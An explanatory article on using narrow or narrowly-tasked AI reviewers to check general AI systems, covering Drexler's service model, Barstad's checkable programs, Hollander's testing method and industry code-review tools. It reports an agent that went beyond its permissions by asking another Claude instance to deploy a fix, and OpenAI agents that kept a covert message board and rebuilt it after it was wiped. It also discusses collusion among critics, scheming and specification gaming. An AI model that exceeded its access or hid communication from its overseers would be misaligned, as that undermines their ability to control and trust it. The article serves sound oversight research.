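# Using narrow AI systems to review and improve the designs of more general AI systems

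## What a narrow reviewer is and what it would check

A narrow reviewer is an automated tool that examines part of a general AI system's design for faults and does little else, though some reviewers also suggest repairs. A general AI system might be a large language model that can write code, plan experiments and answer questions on almost any subject. Its design includes code, data, a training procedure and the ordinary software around the trained model. Narrow reviewers are attractive because people may have good grounds to trust a limited tool while they still lack grounds to trust a general system, and could then use the tool to check the system. How good those grounds are depends on what "narrow" and "trusted" mean, and people use each word in several ways.

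### Senses of "narrow"

A dedicated translation program has a narrow ability because it can turn Finnish into English but cannot write software or plan an experiment. It is still broad in other ways, since its training text covers a wide range of subjects and anyone can enter any passage and get free-form text back.

A system can also have broad ability and very little knowledge. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described how developers might make one. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how short a full description of something can be.) They would take an AI system that can already rewrite AI systems and have it produce the most compact system it can that still passes a broad range of learning tests. Making the system compact would remove whatever general learning does not need, including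 history, biology, any specific plan concerning the outside world, and vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. Drexler compared the resulting system to an infant, who can learn any language but knows none. The developers would then teach each copy one speciality from material they had audited, and restart it from a saved state for each new task so that it kept nothing from the last one. This was a proposal for systems that did not exist in 2015, and Drexler conceded that a capable learner may infer things nobody taught it, and that it may be extremely hard to judge how much it could infer from informal knowledge of the world.

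The limit may lie instead in the task a system receives and the outputs its operators permit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Claude to investigate faults in its running services. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent (a model that acts through other software) that can only write new documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live services. It cannot deploy a fix. The underlying model is fully general, however, and after an upgrade to that model the agent sent an unprompted Slack message to another Claude instance that could write code, asking it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents.

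The two agents together could do something that the investigating agent could not do alone. Drexler had worried about a more extreme case, in which someone combines narrow specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. He wanted his specialists to exchange only technical descriptions over fixed interfaces, but he warned that, because of this risk, these techniques could not ensure safety by themselves. He later expanded the scheme to describe AI development as a collection of services.

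A narrow system is an AI or other automated tool that handles one kind of task, either because it can do nothing else or because its operators restrict its inputs and outputs. If only the restriction makes it narrow, as with Anthropic's investigating agent, it is more accurate to call it "a general system in a narrow role".

### Grounds for trust

People may have verified the reviewer itself. The clearest candidate is a proof checker, a small conventional program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. It can be short enough for experts to read in full, and its users do not need to care who or what wrote the proof. Experts cannot verify a large neural network by reading it this way, because nobody wrote its behaviour down line by line.

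Other reviewers deserve some trust because they could not do serious harm even if they tried. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, builds a strategy around a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the restrictions people have put on them. He has the most advanced general models in mind, and he does not assume that the sweet spot exists. Systems might become useful and dangerous at the same time. Developers might also pass through the safe range too quickly to benefit from it, or fail to get useful work out of the models in that range. It is far easier for a small specialised tool to be harmless. But a harmless reviewer can still do its job badly and approve a dangerous design, which could then cause harm.

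The third ground is a measured record, which companies rely on most in practice. At Anthropic, Clinton writes, new AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", posting comments for a person to approve. His team tries to slip malicious changes past them, and people later check a sample of the changes the reviewers approved on their own. Such a record covers only the cases people tried, with one version of the model and one kind of material. The Slack message, for example, came after a model upgrade. Years of good results on web software would also give little reason to expect good results on the inside of a neural network.

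### The parts of a design

"Checking an AI system" can mean checking several quite different objects, and few tools suit more than one or two of them.

| Part | What it is | Checks that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The conventional programs that define the network and run its training | Reading for bugs, tests, formal proof |
| Training procedure and data | The examples, goals and scoring rules that shape the network | Searches for corrupt or mislabelled data, small trial runs, searches for ways to score well without doing the task |
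| Trained network | The numbers that training produces, often billions of them | Tests of behaviour, study of the internal workings, proofs of limited properties |
| Surrounding software | Filters, permissions, monitors and the tools the system can use | Security review, staged attacks, formal proof |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Checks of each inference and its evidence, searches for counterexamples |

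Source code and the surrounding software are relatively easy to review, because programmers have decades of practice with both. A trained network is harder, because its numbers come without comments, function names or an author who can explain them. AI tools already help with this. Carlsmith mentions models that label the units inside a network, that evaluate another model's outputs during training, and that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on its score. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic says in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude takes part in training-data processing, automated evaluations and safety audits.

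### Proposing, checking and repairing

Review is one step in a cycle. A person or a program proposes a design and a reviewer checks it. The proposer repairs the design and submits it again, or whoever is responsible accepts it. Drexler sketched the cycle for engineering in general. In his version, one specialist turns the user's wishes into a formal description of the task, others generate candidate designs, and others test the candidates in simulation and score them against the requirements. The cycle repeats as needed, and a curator stores designs that are both new and good enough, so that later searches can start from them.

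Claude Ship, a service that Anthropic sells, runs a version of this cycle on ordinary software. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, one component searches a proposed change for faults, tries to refute its own findings, and posts those it can't refute. A second component repairs the change, and a third applies a policy written by the customer's engineers to either approve the change or send it to a person. General models do all of this work. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security flaws, and advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode.

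A possible fault that a reviewer reports is a candidate finding until someone confirms it. A reported fault that proves not to be real is a false alarm, and a real fault that goes unreported is a missed fault. Designers of reviewers usually have to trade false alarms against missed faults. The Anthropic team that builds the programming agent Claude Code has several agents look for bugs in parallel and a separate group vote on each report, and the reviewer posts only the reports that enough voters support. This description comes from @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese trade-press summary of the team's own account. A higher voting threshold would reduce false alarms but let more faults through. Thorough review also costs money. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the price of the commercial version at $15 to $25 for an average review.

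Because most changes are sound, even a reviewer that rarely flags a sound change can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 in every 1,000 changes contain a fault, and that a reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 16 faulty changes and 49 sound ones, and misses the other 4 faulty ones. About three quarters of its findings are false alarms, and somebody has to check all 65.

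Whether something is a fault depends on what the system ought to do. A specification states precisely what a program or system must do or must never do. Clinton gives a rough example, "user A can never read user B's data". Anthropic tests rules like this on particular cases. A formal proof would establish the rule for every case the specification covers, and a proof checker could confirm the proof. But someone would first have to define "read" and "data" exactly, and the proof would not cover rules missing from the specification.

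### Why human review may not keep up

AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build AI. An Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90% in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI wrote more than 80% of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. For September, the company claimed more than 90% of contributions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and Infobae points out that the company admits no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Infobae also notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing, so the May and September figures may not measure quite the same thing.

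Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the code (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). Shares elsewhere have been much lower. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune, found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from American programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

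The volume of changes strains reviewers more than the share does. The number of changes merged each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT. At the invented error rates above, 30,000 changes would bring nearly 1,500 false alarms and 120 missed faults every day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's agents already spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

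Ordinary software companies show the same strain. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study in which Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed work records from more than 700 of them. After companies introduced AI agents, their code grew by 30% on average, but the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. By March 2026 about 80% of the companies used AI in some form for review, but AI agents left only 23.3% of the review comments, so people were still doing most of the reviewing.

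Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further in automating review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the aim as minimizing human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that engineers later undo). According to @IT, a classifier sorts each change by risk, and low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass the automated checks, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share reverted fell by over 40%. That drop is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the automated reviewer contributed, because engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the team also releases new features to its own colleagues first. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of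 the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

Most reviewers in use today are general models given a narrow task. Anthropic's review agents are instances of Claude, each assigned one thing to look for. Its Mythos Preview model, which has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in other people's software, is also a general model. The reviewer is often the same system that wrote the code. Inc. Russia reported that in a survey of 377 engineers and team leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, about 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems produced. These general models are narrow only in their task and output, and the evidence for trusting them as reviewers comes almost entirely from their record with ordinary software.

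## Proposals to divide AI development among narrow tools

Companies developed today's review agents by giving a general model one narrow job after another. Three authors have instead planned how limited tools could share the work of building and checking advanced AI. Eric Drexler would split AI development into many bounded services. Barstad, who calls superintelligence a hobby interest, would have a powerful general system write small checking programs that people can inspect. Yoav Hollander, a verification engineer, would have such a system build a limited machine for each job and then test it much as companies test self-driving cars. None of them could try his plan on the systems he had in mind because those systems did not exist, but Hollander's testing methods have long been used on chips and vehicles.

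### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

The specialists in Drexler's 2015 scheme were safe partly because they knew little. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he relied more on limiting their tasks. He argued that a translation program gets better as it learns about history and chemistry, but still only translates text. He called a collection of such services Comprehensive AI Services if together they could do any job people want done, including developing new services. A single service might far exceed human ability at its task, but none would have to be a general agent that pursues goals across the whole world.

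Drexler developed his earlier engineering design cycle in more detail to show how the services would fit together. Suppose a company wants software to decide which files an AI agent may open.

1. A conversational interface talks with the company's staff, looks at their sketches and earlier designs, and produces an informal description. The agent should see project files but never personnel records.
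2. Another system turns the description into a technical specification, which lists file types, permitted actions and a time limit for each decision. Staff and system revise it together.
3. At the core, some components propose designs while others simulate them and score them against the specification. They also score them against constraints that nobody wrote down, such as not locking staff out of their own work.
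4. A shared library stores useful new designs in a form that later searches can reuse.
5. AI tools screen the finished design and compare it with its competitors before the company deploys it. Experience from real use then informs later designs.

Other AI systems design and upgrade the tools that carry out these steps. Drexler noted that human engineers already organise design this way, and that a single general agent would have to do all the same jobs internally. He expected the components to stay on task because developers select them for performance, and a component that spends effort on anything else performs worse. Selection has this effect only when straying lowers the performance that developers measure. If a component can raise its score by going outside its task, selection will favour components that do so.

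Drexler also wanted people to oversee fast AI research without holding it up, so he distinguished taking part in research from guiding or monitoring it. Someone who must approve every experiment is taking part, and the research has to wait for them. People guide research by setting objectives and assessing results. They monitor it by watching information flows, resource use and the abilities of new components, and they step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so they need not slow it. Drexler limited the argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, and did not specify what monitors should look for. Even in basic research, a monitor who finds a fault late may have to undo several generations of work that built on it.

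AI critics would do much of this checking. During development, they would look for goals and mechanisms that could lead a system to make harmful plans. After deployment, they would examine the system's plans and actions, warn people about problems and sometimes intervene. Drexler wanted critics with abilities comparable to those of the systems they checked, so they would be narrow only in their task.

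Capable AI critics might collude with the system they are supposed to check. Drexler replied that collusion requires particular conditions that designers can remove.

| What makes collusion easier | What Drexler would do |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to cooperate | Use many proposers and critics |
| Partial cooperation is enough | Let any one critic expose a misleading answer |
| The systems share a history and objectives | Build them differently and have them compete |
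| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Use fixed copies without memory, each making a single decision |
| They all know that these conditions hold | Tell each system only what its task requires |

He thought engineers would make most of these choices anyway, because varied proposals and varied critics produce better answers. Variety among critics can make a deceptive answer much more likely to be caught. If, hypothetically, each of ten critics has a 30% chance of exposing the deception, all ten miss it only about 3% of the time if their errors are independent. If the ten are copies that miss the same things, they all miss it 70% of the time, the same as a single critic.

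In the worst case Drexler considered, nearly isolated superintelligent systems deduce each other's existence and try to coordinate. He answered that they would also deduce the existence of judges and competitors unlike themselves, and see that collusion was risky or infeasible. His whole argument depends on developers being able to control what information reaches each system.

### Objections to Drexler, and his record by 2026

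Critics mostly doubted that people would build only services. In online discussions they argued that a unified agent may work better than a collection of services, and that somebody could assemble an agent out of services or use the services to design one. An actor who hoped to seize power before anyone else could prepare would have a strong motive to build an agent this way. Some also argued that researchers might find one learning algorithm good enough for every task, and so would not need to build services one by one.

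Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling value, because services can do the same work with less difficulty and risk. He conceded that services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors, but he expected such agents to appear in a world that already had very capable services to reduce the danger. His argument is reasonable for ordinary customers but weaker for an actor who wants an advantage over everyone else and will accept the risk. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) thought that services might be safer and easier to control, but still worried about malicious users and about whether the systems would optimise for broadly good outcomes.

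Drexler's predictions have a mixed record as of October 2026. He was right that AI would speed up its own development by taking over ordinary research and engineering tasks. By Anthropic's figures, Claude writes most of the company's code, and that code passes through a shared codebase with tests and reviewers. This is much closer to what Drexler described than to the older idea of a single system privately rewriting itself. He was also right about the division of labour, which appears in services such as Anthropic's Claude Ship.

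Drexler was less accurate about what would fill those roles. He expected real engineering systems to use components even more specialised than the ones in his sketch, but companies have mostly used the same general model in every role, often including the review of its own code. A defender of Drexler could reply that a model with broad knowledge and a bounded task is what he meant by a service. But the tasks have not always stayed bounded. Anthropic's investigating agent, for example, asked another agent to push a fix.

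His expectation that developers would naturally prevent collusion now looks doubtful too. In August 2026 Hollander, writing for his company Foretellix, relayed a report that OpenAI's agents had been running a covert message board inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days by another route. Hollander wrote this before OpenAI published its full account. The case shows that a leading developer failed to keep its agents isolated, and agents that can leave each other messages have a shared memory, whether or not their designers intended it. But secret messages are not necessarily a plot to deceive a reviewer, and the case leaves open whether truly diverse and isolated systems could collude.

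Anthropic's agents also still spend most of their session time waiting for a person, so in Drexler's terms people are still taking part in the work and have not moved outside the loop.

### Barstad's small checking programs

Barstad cites Drexler as an influence but starts from a worse situation, in which people already have a superintelligent general system that may only be pretending to share their aims. If they ask it for an answer with an explanation, they may get a persuasive wrong answer. Barstad would instead ask it for a program that finds answers to that kind of question. In his simplest example, people who want good chess moves ask for a program that searches for them. The system could easily slant one answer to suit one occasion, but slanting a program is harder when it has to work on many positions and people can read its code and play it against other chess programs.

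He calls this kind of tool a "specialized transparent verifiable program". It is specialised if it handles a limited range of tasks, perhaps only one, with inputs in a set format. It is transparent if its code is no harder to understand than the task requires, and any part that people cannot read, such as a neural network, has a small and restricted job. It is verifiable if people can check it through proofs, tests or comparison with real data. All three properties come in degrees, and the program need not be a narrow AI.

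Several of Barstad's programs would review software. One looks for bugs, although Barstad does not expect a program that understands only code to find them all reliably. Another proposes tests, and a third rewrites code to make it faster or easier to read and supplies a proof that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. A simple rewrite might replace a + b with b + a, which is safe if a and b are numbers but not if they are pieces of text to be joined in order. A single input on which the two versions differ would refute the proof and cast doubt on the proof system and whoever made it. Barstad also wants tools that search for code that matters only for a few inputs, pointing out that a calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious.

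His most distinctive check turns a description into code, the code back into a description, and that description into code again, using a different program for each step. A hypothetical company could start with a description of the limit it wants to place on its AI agent's spending.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A person writes the rule | "The agent may spend up to $100 a day without approval." |
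| Program A writes code from the rule | `allow if payment <= 100` |
| Program B describes the code without seeing the rule | "Allow any payment of $100 or less." |
| Program C writes code from B's description alone | `allow if payment <= 100` |

Comparing the two descriptions shows that "a day" has disappeared, so the agent could make fifty payments of $100 in one afternoon and the code would allow them all. Comparing the two pieces of code doesn't reveal this, because they agree on every payment.

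Suppose Program A then corrects the code to keep a running total. Another tool can search for programs that fit the same description but behave differently. One version resets the total at midnight, and another totals spending over the previous 24 hours. If the agent spends $60 at 11 p.m. and $60 at 1 a.m., the midnight version allows both payments and the 24-hour version blocks the second. Because the rule is ambiguous, its writer has to decide which version they intended.

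Comparing A's code with C's can expose something Program A has hidden, such as a line that allows any payment to one particular account. If Program B mentions that line, a person can see it. If B leaves it out, C's code will lack it, and an attempt to prove the two versions equivalent will fail. Random tests would probably never try that account. The check can still miss the line if one hostile system wrote all three programs and arranged for B to pass the exception to C in wording that a person would overlook.

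Barstad raises this kind of objection himself, in a dialogue with an imaginary friend. A hostile system might write tools that pass every check but still contain harmful behaviour, spread so subtly that nobody could point to the lines responsible. He leaves open whether anyone could rule this out. To make such behaviour harder to hide, he proposes having separate tools write the parts of a program, having different systems build the same function on different principles so that people can compare the outputs, and using other tools to simplify each program until special cases stand out.

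Barstad also argues that a superintelligent system ought to write far more transparent programs than people can, so it would look suspicious if it did not. This is weak evidence, because people may not be able to tell whether the system is holding back or the task does not allow a simple program. The difference matters for his plan, which assumes that tools can be small and readable but still useful enough to check complex AI. He says he has no watertight argument for this, only a "somewhat optimistic" gut feeling. The assumption is easiest to accept for tools that rewrite code and prove the result equivalent, and much harder to accept for another tool he wants, which would predict how a person would judge an argument.

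### Hollander's verification-and-validation method

Hollander (2025) proposed applying coverage-driven verification, a testing method he helped originate, to general AI systems. The method became standard for testing chips, and companies now use it heavily for self-driving vehicles. Hollander has long experience with this kind of testing and a commercial interest in it through Foretellix, which sells it. Under his proposal, instead of telling a general system to "do X", people would tell it to build and verify a "machine-for-X", such as a self-driving car or a machine for finding a cure for cancer. The machine could not radically improve itself. The general system would have to design any new version, which would go through the same checks.

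Foretellix's *The V&V method* proposes that general AI systems and people together check a narrow system. (V&V stands for verification and validation: checking that a machine meets its specification, and that the specification describes what people need.) The general systems and people would write and criticise a safety case, and people would make the final decision about deployment. The AI reviewers would be general systems in narrow roles. The proposal avoids part of the difficulty of checking a general system by deploying a more limited one instead.

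*Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes how engineers check vehicles today, using simulators and automatic checkers with some help from AI. The engineers list "risk dimensions", such as road layout, weather, equipment faults and the behaviour of other drivers. Software generates scenarios that combine these dimensions and simulates the vehicle in them. Automatic checkers flag collisions and warning signs such as near misses. On a typical Monday, the engineers group the weekend's failures, look for areas they have barely tested, refine the scenarios and start new runs. Developers fix the faults, and the process repeats.

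This kind of testing is never complete. If there were seven dimensions with five possible values each, for example, there would be 78,125 combinations, even before varying details such as speed. But there would be only 525 pairs of values, and each run would cover 21 of them, so random mixing would soon try most pairs. This is one reason Hollander recommends shallow mixing of many dimensions. He cites a self-driving Cruise car that hit a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. A test plan that varied one thing at a time could easily miss that combination.

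Mixing also helps engineers find what Hollander calls "spec bugs", where the stated requirements fail to capture what people want. A delivery robot once stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. A military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, as its programmers had intended, and soldiers called a fatal air strike on themselves.

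Such faults often appear when engineers improve a machine or use it somewhere new, so Hollander wants full checks for every version and every new setting. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded because of a fault in reused software. The companies he takes as models also separate design from checking, and he says their checking teams are often larger than the design teams and have every incentive to find important bugs. The companies might first deploy a vehicle only in certain areas, weather and hours, and they widen those limits only after testing the wider range, mostly in simulation.

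Hollander admits that the main weakness of his plan is that it works only if the general system follows the process and accepts human vetoes. He offers no way to make it do so. Collusion among the systems that design, check and criticise could make the method fail. He also accepts that some requests do not correspond to any separate machine, and that competition may lead people to do only part of the checking.

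Several readers asked how Hollander could call the method practical when he had no solution for scheming, in which a system deliberately deceives its overseers. He replied that scheming could in theory defeat any oversight method, and that his at least makes scheming harder. Repeated tests catch the milder problem of specification gaming, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. For example, an AI player in a boat-racing game went round in loops instead of racing. Every run also leaves records, and people can easily order new simulations, so a schemer always risks exposure. That risk depends on keeping the simulator and the records out of the schemer's control, which is difficult if general systems run much of the checking.

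He has since become more specific about where the method should work. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), he was fairly confident that his field's tools could help with many forms of misalignment, but much less confident about strategic deception. A month later he called checking an advanced model that is already misaligned "extremely hard" and compared it to computer security, where an opponent actively looks for gaps. He thinks coverage-driven testing suits models that are already mostly aligned, where the job is to find the odd cases in which they go wrong.

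For those models, he now proposes using the method during training. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) describes his "rewind-fix-check loop", in which developers return to the last saved copy of the model from before the problem began, try a different training fix, test the result under heavy pressure and repeat until it holds up. Laboratories already retrain and retest models after failures. Hollander would add an explicit map of the situations they have tested, so that each failure leads to a family of new tests and the untested areas stay on record as known risks. Repeated retraining may be slow and expensive, and the loop depends on finding a saved copy that was sound. OpenAI's agents had used their message board for about two months before the company wiped it without knowing it was there, and any copy saved in that time could have looked sound.

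## AI tools that read code and report faults

Drexler's critic systems and Barstad's bug-finding program are still proposals, but companies and volunteers already use AI on a large scale to read code and report faults. Nearly all of these tools are general models used in a narrow role, and they read ordinary software almost exclusively, such as web browsers and encryption libraries. Their record is still relevant to checking AI systems because the programs that train and run a general system are also software.

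### From source code to a confirmed fault

Anthropic's public dashboard of vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) includes one that Claude found in OpenSC, open-source software for smart cards (Anthropic, 2026). While reading a configuration file, a function copied a value into a 32-byte space without checking that it would fit, so a longer value would overwrite the memory next to that space. A reviewer would typically handle such a fault in six steps.

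1. It gathers the function, the code that calls it and any available context. The most useful context is often a threat model, which describes the inputs an attacker could control and the parts of the system that the developers trust.
2. It generates candidate findings. Here, the candidate is that an overlong value would overflow the space.
3. It tries to reproduce the fault by writing a file with, say, a 100-byte value, running the program on it and watching for the overflow.
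4. It removes duplicates. Two copies of a model may report the same missing check in different words, or somebody may have reported it months ago.
5. It rates the severity. If only the computer's owner can edit the file, an attacker gains little, but the same mistake in code that reads messages from the internet could be critical. The published rating for the OpenSC fault is low.
6. It passes the report to a person, who confirms the fault. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, then decides whether and how to repair it.

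A successful reproduction saves people a lot of work. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said an engineer can verify a report right away if it comes with a working exploit (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). But a real fault may fail to reproduce if it depends on rare timing, and an attacker may have no use for a crash that does reproduce.

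Good context can prevent false alarms before anyone runs anything. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5, a general model. The teams behind more than 180 repositories had signed up to write threat models first, and security staff reviewed each one. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less because Mythos did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The foundation also reported few false alarms but gave no rate.

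The human work of handling fault reports can take the longest. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. For each security report, he checks the claim, judges its importance, writes a fix, works out when the fault entered the code, writes a public advisory, and discusses all this with the person who reported it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that this work was taking up almost all his days in May 2026, even though the reports were better than ever.

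### How this differs from static analysis and fuzzing

Programmers had automatic tools for finding faults long before language models. A static analyser applies fixed rules to source code without running it. For example, a rule might flag any function that returns "ok" even when it fails to save a record. The analyser gives the same result every time and can check millions of lines with little computation, but it cannot determine whether the programmer had a good reason for the pattern.

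A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes and memory errors. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has done this continuously for critical open-source projects since 2016, according to the Atlantic Council. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so it is easy to reproduce. However, a fuzzer can test only the parts of a program that its inputs reach, and it usually detects only faults with a visible symptom.

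Some serious faults don't make a program crash. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, Claude found a function that decrypted messages without checking the tag that shows whether anyone has altered them, so the program would accept an altered message. A language model can find the omission by comparing the code with what the encryption method requires. A fuzzer could find it too, but only if somebody had written a test that altered the tag and expected the program to reject the message.

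Reviewers can combine these methods. Anthropic's candidates include both crashes and Claude's hypotheses about possible vulnerabilities, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). A language model can also write inputs for a fuzzer or investigate a static analyser's warnings.

Static analysers and language models can give very different results on the same code. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, built a static analyser that looks for programs that conceal their own failures, and compared it with a language model. The analyser reported 44 times as many findings as the model. The extra findings are not necessarily all real faults, since Parris concedes that some of the flagged patterns are intentional, and he was testing his own tool. Still, when a language model reports few faults, the reason may be a high threshold for reporting rather than sound code.

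Parris also used the analyser to compare 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per AI-attributed file and 0.242 per human-written file. If that difference holds, AI-written code more often hides its failures, and a reviewer that looks mainly for crashes would be poorly suited to reviewing it.

### What a clean report shows

Suppose a company has 1,000 modules (separate parts of a program), 10 of them faulty. A reviewer catches 90% of the faulty modules and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

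| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound modules | about 49 | about 941 | 990 |

Only about 9 of the 58 flags are real, again because most modules are sound.

The review gives much more assurance about a single module than about the whole program. A module picked at random had a 1% chance of being faulty before the review, and has about a 0.1% chance if the reviewer does not flag it. But an attacker may need only one fault. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten faults is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one fault remains after the company has repaired everything the reviewer found.

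If the reviewer flagged nothing, the company should suspect that it had not run properly, because it ought to have produced about 49 false alarms.

Suppose that trying to reproduce the reported faults eliminates nine in ten of the false alarms, but also discards one real fault that is hard to trigger. The company then has about 13 reports to read, 8 of them real, which is far better for the people who read them, but it has missed two faults instead of one. A high share of confirmed findings therefore doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed.

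The 65% figure would also change if the reviewer tended to miss the same kinds of fault. In an extreme case, it might find all ten faults nine times out of ten and otherwise miss all ten because they share a feature it cannot detect. It would still catch 90% of faults on average, and the chance of leaving any behind would fall to 10%, but running it again would not find the faults it had missed.

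Nobody knows how many faults real software contains, so researchers usually measure how many known faults a tool misses. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. Success on known vulnerabilities may not carry over to ones that nobody has found yet.

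The history of curl shows that a scan can find few faults and still miss many. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier general model than Mythos 5, reported five findings in curl. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability, according to Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). That October, the project prepared a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Programmers may have introduced some of them after the scan, but they are unlikely to have introduced them all in a few months.

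### Early tests: CriticGPT and the AI Cyber Challenge

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early example of one AI system reviewing another's work. OpenAI built it by training a general model from its GPT-4 family for the narrow task of criticising ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into that code and described each one as if they had just found it. They also rated competing critiques, and OpenAI used the ratings to train the critic. Because the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could count the bugs the critic missed and the ones it made up.

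McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also tested their critic, CriticGPT, on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. LLM critics caught more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. These teams still missed bugs. OpenAI said people with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time.

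These results came from short answers with errors that a critic could point to in one place. Faults in a large program are often harder to find because they depend on several distant pieces of code, so CriticGPT's scores provide little evidence of how well it would find them.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested reviewers on much larger programs in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems combined general language models with conventional methods such as fuzzing, and had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. By DARPA's account, the teams found 54 of them, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

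Because DARPA planted the vulnerabilities, it could count the ones the systems missed, which developers usually cannot do with real software. The total of 54 combines the findings of seven systems, so a company that bought one of them would probably find fewer. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

### Claude and Firefox

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. This was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier general model. These were confirmed faults, since Mozilla fixed them, but the figures leave out candidates that Mozilla rejected, so they cannot be used to calculate a false alarm rate. They also do not separate the effect of the better model from that of a longer or better-organised search.

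Anthropic also tested how well its models could exploit 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' JavaScript code, giving each model five attempts per vulnerability. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). A working exploit is strong evidence that a vulnerability is real, so this skill helps with reproducing reported faults. But each attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, and Anthropic had removed the browser sandbox that limits the damage an exploit can do. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the test.

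### Project Glasswing from launch to November

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Within weeks, the first partners reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false alarm rate lower than human testers'.

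Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its dashboard tracks the findings, which include results from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
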